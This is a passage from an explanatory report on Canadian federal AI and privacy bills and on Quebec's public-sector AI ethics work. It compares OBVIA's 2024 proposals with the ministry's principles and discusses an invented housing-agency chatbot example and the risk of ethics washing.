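The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", lower the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose effect would depend on the details. Many of those details are undecided. Later regulations will largely determine which services the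 law covers, according to the law firm BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*. Critics had faulted AIDA for likewise leaving the definition of "high-impact" systems to later regulations. The bill was at second reading in August 2026.

C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission with the kind of power that AIDA's commissioner lacked. The law firm Osler, in *Bill C-34 at a glance*, puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* that Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" and fines in the billions. At 3%, only a company with more than $33 billion in revenue could be fined $1 billion. The commission's powers are close to what proposal 1 asked for, but this is not evidence that OBVIA influenced the bill, since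 the privacy part of C-27 already contained penalties on the same scale in 2022.

Bill C-36, which Solomon tabled on 15 June, would replace the 25-year-old federal privacy law for businesses and add rights against automated decisions. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the maximum fine would be $25 million or 5% of global revenue, but the law is not expected to take effect until about 2030. The new commission could impose fines and would also take over supervision of companies' privacy practices from the independent privacy commissioner. The digital rights group OpenMedia objects, in *Fix Bill C-36*, that the cabinet would appoint the commission and that it would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Marchildon and colleagues had made almost the same objection to AIDA's commissioner.

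Together the bills cover less of AI than AIDA would have. They deal with chatbots and personal data, while the 2024 report proposed rules for foundation models regardless of their use. A company that builds a model for writing software or controlling machinery could fall largely outside both bills.

### Canada's call for a global safety board

Canada has also sought international rules. By December 2026, Carney and Solomon were promoting a "global technology stability board", which Solomon said Canada urgently needed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*.

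Marchildon and colleagues had called the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety that Canada signed, symbolic because it was vague and non-binding. A new international agreement could be open to the same objection. If it called for outside testing only where a developer thought it appropriate, the developer could decline a test that would delay a launch or expose trade secrets. Canada could close that gap by writing the tests into its own law, at least for models that companies sell in Canada. Under the compulsory audits of proposal 3, the law would determine when testing must happen, and a company that refused would face a penalty.

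## Ethics as a practice: the work with Quebec's public bodies

A lawful AI system may still be a bad idea for a particular school, hospital or ministry. The last four proposals of the 2024 report address this kind of judgment. Marchildon and colleagues see ethics as complementing law before, within and after it. Before a law exists, ethical reflection means considering whether society needs one and what it should protect. Afterwards, it helps an organisation decide whether a permitted use fits its mission and values. Marchildon's work with public bodies mostly concerns these organisational decisions.

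### Proposals 4 to 7

Under Proposal 4, developers should rely on charters, methods and tools that people have debated and recognised in public. The paper reports that there are a few hundred ethical charters and declarations on AI, and that an OECD catalogue lists nearly 700 tools for applying them. With so many available, a company could choose the least demanding, and the paper offers no way to rank them.

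According to Proposal 5, a charter is not enough, and organisations should treat ethics as a shared process of critical reflection, inquiry and evaluation, from the first idea for a system until its introduction into society. The proposal cites two of Marchildon's own texts, from 2021 and 2023, for this view. It also calls for the people a system may affect to take part, whereas the discussion now often includes only developers, experts and sometimes regulators. The discussion should take place in several settings at once, including government, industry, research and public forums, so that more people can join.

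This process depends on deliberation, in which people give reasons, hear objections and may change their minds. The 2024 report cites *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA* ("Ethics at the heart of AI"), a 2023 work by Lyse Langlois, Marchildon and others, on the importance of reflection and deliberation in AI ethics. In the report, participants have to judge from several perspectives whether a system's effects would advance the values they hold and the kind of society they want.

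The idea of ethics as inquiry is close to pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Marchildon argued for a pragmatist approach in a 2017 work with André Lacroix and Luc Bégin. *Former à l'éthique de l'IA en enseignement supérieur* (Bruneault, Sabourin Laflamme and Mondoux, 2022) builds on that work in a competence framework for teaching AI ethics in colleges and universities. Pragmatists hold that all knowledge is open to revision, so no single principle can settle every case in advance. On this view, knowing moral theories or obeying a professional code does not make someone ethically competent. The person must also be able to make sense of a difficult situation and question the rules themselves. The framework lists Marchildon as one of 26 interviewees, not as an author. Bruneault and colleagues, from Cégep André-Laurendeau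 and the Université du Québec à Montréal, also presented a draft to researchers in OBVIA's ethics axis.

Proposal 6 concerns the skills people need to take part. The general public, young and old, needs to understand AI and develop ethical competence. Regulators and public decision-makers often know too little about the technology, while developers mainly need ethical sensitivity. Proposal 7 would give citizens a role in judging whether AI systems are acceptable and in steering their development. It would also continue investment in publicly funded AI so that some systems serve the public interest from the start.

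### A chatbot, from first idea to daily use

The publication includes no worked example, so this one is invented. A Quebec agency that pays a housing allowance is considering a chatbot to answer applicants' questions.

The agency starts with only a complaint that people wait too long on the phone, so the first step of the inquiry is to find out why. Staff who take the calls may report that most callers are stuck on the same page of the form, in which case rewriting the page would be cheaper than buying a chatbot. Tenants' groups may say that callers want someone to look at their file, which a general chatbot cannot do. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a statement of principles that public bodies must apply, partly overlaps with this inquiry. It suggests that an agency show in its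 business case that AI is essential to solving the problem or would improve a process. But a project team can write a business case alone, whereas proposal 5 would involve the callers.

If a chatbot still looks useful, the participants turn to the values at stake. In workshops on government AI, Jacob and Brousseau (2024, *L'IA dans le secteur public*) used questions that would suit this stage: which values are in tension, where the tension comes from, who bears the consequences and what might resolve it. Here, the tension is between accuracy and quick answers at any hour. If the chatbot handles 50,000 questions a year and gets 2% wrong, it gives 1,000 wrong answers, and some people may not apply for money they are entitled to. They may never discover the mistake, so the agency cannot rely on complaints to find it. The agency might therefore limit the chatbot to explaining the form and send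 questions about eligibility to a person.

The next steps are buying and testing the chatbot. If the project uses personal information, Quebec law requires an assessment of its effects on privacy. The ministry's principles also favour Quebec or other Canadian suppliers that host their systems in Quebec. Applicants with limited French or little computer experience should test the chatbot, because staff tend to phrase questions the way the form does. The agency should also decide before the trial what error rate would end the project, since it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it gets once it has spent the money.

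Once the chatbot is in use, the agency tells people that they are dealing with AI, keeps the phone line open and has staff check samples of the conversations. OBVIA's *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (2026), a brief to Quebec's ombudsman, also recommends clear and accessible ways to identify, contest and correct errors. The inquiry starts again if the supplier changes the model or applicants begin using the chatbot for something the agency did not foresee.

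In 2024 the Quebec government's AI expertise centre had a mandate to develop a prototype generative AI chatbot, according to the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique. The Gouvernement du Québec's instruction *Suspension de l'utilisation des assistants virtuels s'appuyant sur l'intelligence artificielle générative* suspended public bodies' use of virtual assistants based on generative AI. Public bodies also have general rules for generative AI and a practical guide, in which the Gouvernement du Québec (2025) asks them to act in proportion to a system's risks and benefits.

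The 2024 report does not explain what happens when the participants disagree. Tenants' groups may reject the chatbot while managers want it, and the report proposes neither a vote nor a veto. The ministry's statement makes the agency fully responsible for the system's decisions and effects. In practice, managers would probably decide, and the other participants' influence would depend on how willing managers were to listen.

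### The ministry's framework

When OBVIA published its job notice in February 2023, the ethics axis was already helping Quebec's Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology with a framework for responsible AI. It remains unclear who got the research contract, what that person delivered and whether the ministry used it.

The closest documented collaboration is Jacob and Brousseau's study, which the ministry helped fund. Steve Jacob, a political scientist at Université Laval, directs OBVIA's collaboration with public bodies. The study describes eleven AI systems that public organisations in OECD countries had deployed or were developing, including software that detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls and a fleet of robots for maintaining offshore wind farms. Between 15 June and 5 July 2023, Jacob and Brousseau held three workshops with members of the ethics axis to discuss the ethical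 questions these systems raise. Marchildon is one of thirteen participants who agreed to be named.

The participants wanted enough information to understand and evaluate a system throughout its life, and they wanted a human to remain involved in decisions. They also wanted services to continue if a system failed or was attacked. Several worried about the role of private companies.

Jacob and Brousseau call the study exploratory, which fits its limited scope. Each workshop brought together five to seven people and covered four cases in two hours at most. The participants were specialists rather than users of the services, and they relied on written case descriptions. Jacob and Brousseau had compiled these from public sources and left out the most controversial cases, such as the Dutch algorithm that led to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. The study's dates and partners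 fit the February notice, but that is not enough to identify it as the product of the contract.

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique followed with its own rules in 2024. An order of 28 February set requirements for public bodies that use AI and allows the government to check whether they comply (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2024). On 27 June, the ministry adopted a first statement of principles (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2024). *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2025) replaced it in December 2025 with the current statement of twelve principles. The table compares the 2024 report with the current statement and with the ministry's action plan, *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2025).

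| The 2024 report | Closest match in the ministry's documents |
|---|---|
| Proposal 4: publicly debated ethical tools | Twelve principles that the ministry drafted itself |
| Proposal 5: inquiry throughout a system's life | Principles that apply at every stage, from planning to withdrawal |
| Proposal 6: AI literacy and ethical competence | Staff training on the issues AI raises and on good practice |
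| Proposal 7: citizens help to judge and steer AI | People at risk of digital exclusion can take part in design; the ministry postponed a wider consultation |

The overlap is weak evidence of OBVIA's influence. The statement does not mention OBVIA, and it cites the OECD for the stages of a system's life. Quebec's strategy for AI in public administration, which the action plan implements, dates from June 2021, well before the research contract. Both groups could have drawn on the same international texts. Antoine Boudreau LeBlanc, who co-wrote the 2024 report, was scientist in residence at the ministry, so ideas may also have passed between them informally, but no document shows that any principle came about this way.

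The texts differ most over what counts as ethical conduct. For each principle, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique gives an example of how a public body can show that it complies, such as a written opinion from its information security officer, an environmental assessment or proof that staff took a course. An auditor can check such evidence more easily than the quality of a discussion. But none of the examples involves people outside the public body in deliberating on whether to adopt the system.

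The action plan has the same gap. Its first objective is to maintain a dialogue with citizens so that AI becomes socially acceptable. The only measure listed for that objective is to identify where AI could reduce the digital divide, which the ministry plans to do with Quebec's AI sector. In December 2025, the same month as the revised statement, OBVIA (2025) published a briefing note urging public bodies to let the public take part in AI projects.

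It is now uncertain who will carry this work forward. Boudreau (2026) reported in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* that Quebec's Parti Québécois government began to dismantle the ministry in November 2026. Closing a ministry does not in itself repeal its orders, but someone else will have to enforce and update them.

### *Prêt pour l'IA* and its call for a law

In February 2024, a month after OBVIA's report, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) published *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"). The council, which advises the Quebec government on innovation, had led a broad consultation on how the province should govern AI. Its recommendations included a framework law on AI and a public register of the AI systems used in public administration.

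Researchers connected with OBVIA took part. Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at Sherbrooke whose research chair OBVIA co-sponsors, co-led the work on governance. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) lists Dave Anctil and Céline Castets-Renard, who both co-wrote OBVIA's 2024 report, among the people consulted on the same theme. There is no clear evidence that Marchildon took part. The following month, OBVIA's *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* (2024) suggested how researchers could support the recommendations, mainly through awareness workshops, courses and public education in critical thinking. These suggestions are close to proposal 6.

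The government acted faster on the register than on the law. In response to the recommendation, the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) required public bodies to declare to its chief information officer every project or other initiative that uses AI. This requirement does not in itself give the public a register to consult. In its *Considérations sur l'arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*, the SFPQ, a public service union, called the declaration a step in the right direction but found other elements missing from the order.

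The action plan committed the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique only to keep analysing existing law and to draft proposals for change "si requis" (if required). The plan lists this measure as a continuation from the 2021–2023 plan, so the study began before the council called for a law. The council's work also unintentionally delayed public participation, because the ministry gave it as the reason for postponing its own consultation of citizens on AI in public administration.

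### The people who advise on ethics

A public body's ethics advisers would do much of the work that proposals 5 and 6 describe. In Quebec, these advisers used to mainly enforce rules of conduct. Their role later widened to include values, training and support for colleagues, and AI now adds questions that many of them never trained for.

A current study examines how these advisers are coping. Joé T. Martineau, who holds a chair in organisational ethics and AI governance at HEC Montréal, leads it with Marchildon and a doctoral student, Fatima Ezzahra Rahni. Its funding comes from IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research consortium, not from OBVIA. Martineau and Rahni explain in *L'éthique organisationnelle à l'ère de l'IA* that the team wants to know how advisers interpret and handle ethical problems in their daily work, which skills they think the digital transition requires, and what support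 they need to develop those skills.

By the summer of 2026, the team had conducted 16 semi-structured interviews of about an hour each with people in ethics and compliance posts in the public and private sectors. It planned an online questionnaire for the autumn to deepen and validate the results. The findings presented so far are preliminary and come only from the public-sector interviews. They can show what kinds of difficulties advisers face, but not how common each one is. Because the participants describe their own competence, the study also cannot establish whether better-trained advisers lead an organisation to make better decisions about AI.

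Like the 2024 report, Martineau and Rahni warn that staff who rely on AI may lose skills. They add that it can be difficult to establish how a system arrived at a harmful recommendation and who is responsible. An adviser who cannot question the technical staff about such matters will contribute little to the kind of inquiry proposal 5 describes.

### When process becomes a façade

Marchildon and colleagues criticise companies for ethics washing, but public agencies can do it too, through processes as well as declarations. An agency can hold a workshop, send its staff on a course and then install the chatbot it had already chosen. The agency may then be harder to criticise, because it can say that it consulted everyone.

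The Montreal Declaration gives this objection some weight, because it seems to have helped its signatories' reputations more clearly than it has changed their conduct. Hundreds of citizens, experts and decision-makers took part in the year of deliberation that produced it, so it is the kind of publicly debated text that proposal 4 recommends. In OBVIA's *Action IA* (2024), a summary of an industry meeting, Antoine Congost of IVADO reports that most signatory organisations still find the declaration relevant, and that it helps them attract talent, funding and partners. Few, however, report any change within their own structures. Congost also gives examples of practical use, including a guide for health entrepreneurs, and notes that the effects are hard to measure.

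Marchildon and colleagues anticipate the problem and set conditions for avoiding it. An organisation's practices must match the principles it endorses. The inquiry must continue throughout a system's life and include the people the system may affect. Most importantly, the system must change in response to ethical and social concerns. Without concrete changes, they warn, people are likely to see the consultations as a sham.

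The last condition is the most useful because outsiders can check it. In the chatbot example, they could ask whether the agency narrowed what the chatbot does, delayed its launch or dropped it after hearing from applicants. An honest consultation may also confirm the original plan, so a lack of change does not prove bad faith. It would help if the agency published a list of the open decisions before the consultation and, afterwards, an account of what it changed and why it rejected the other suggestions.

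The report does not call for such a record or specify who would judge it. If the agency does so, it will be assessing its own work, which the report rejects for AI companies. Quebec already has a possible remedy, since the government can check whether public bodies follow the statement of principles. It could ask to see the record of the consultation along with the proof of staff training.
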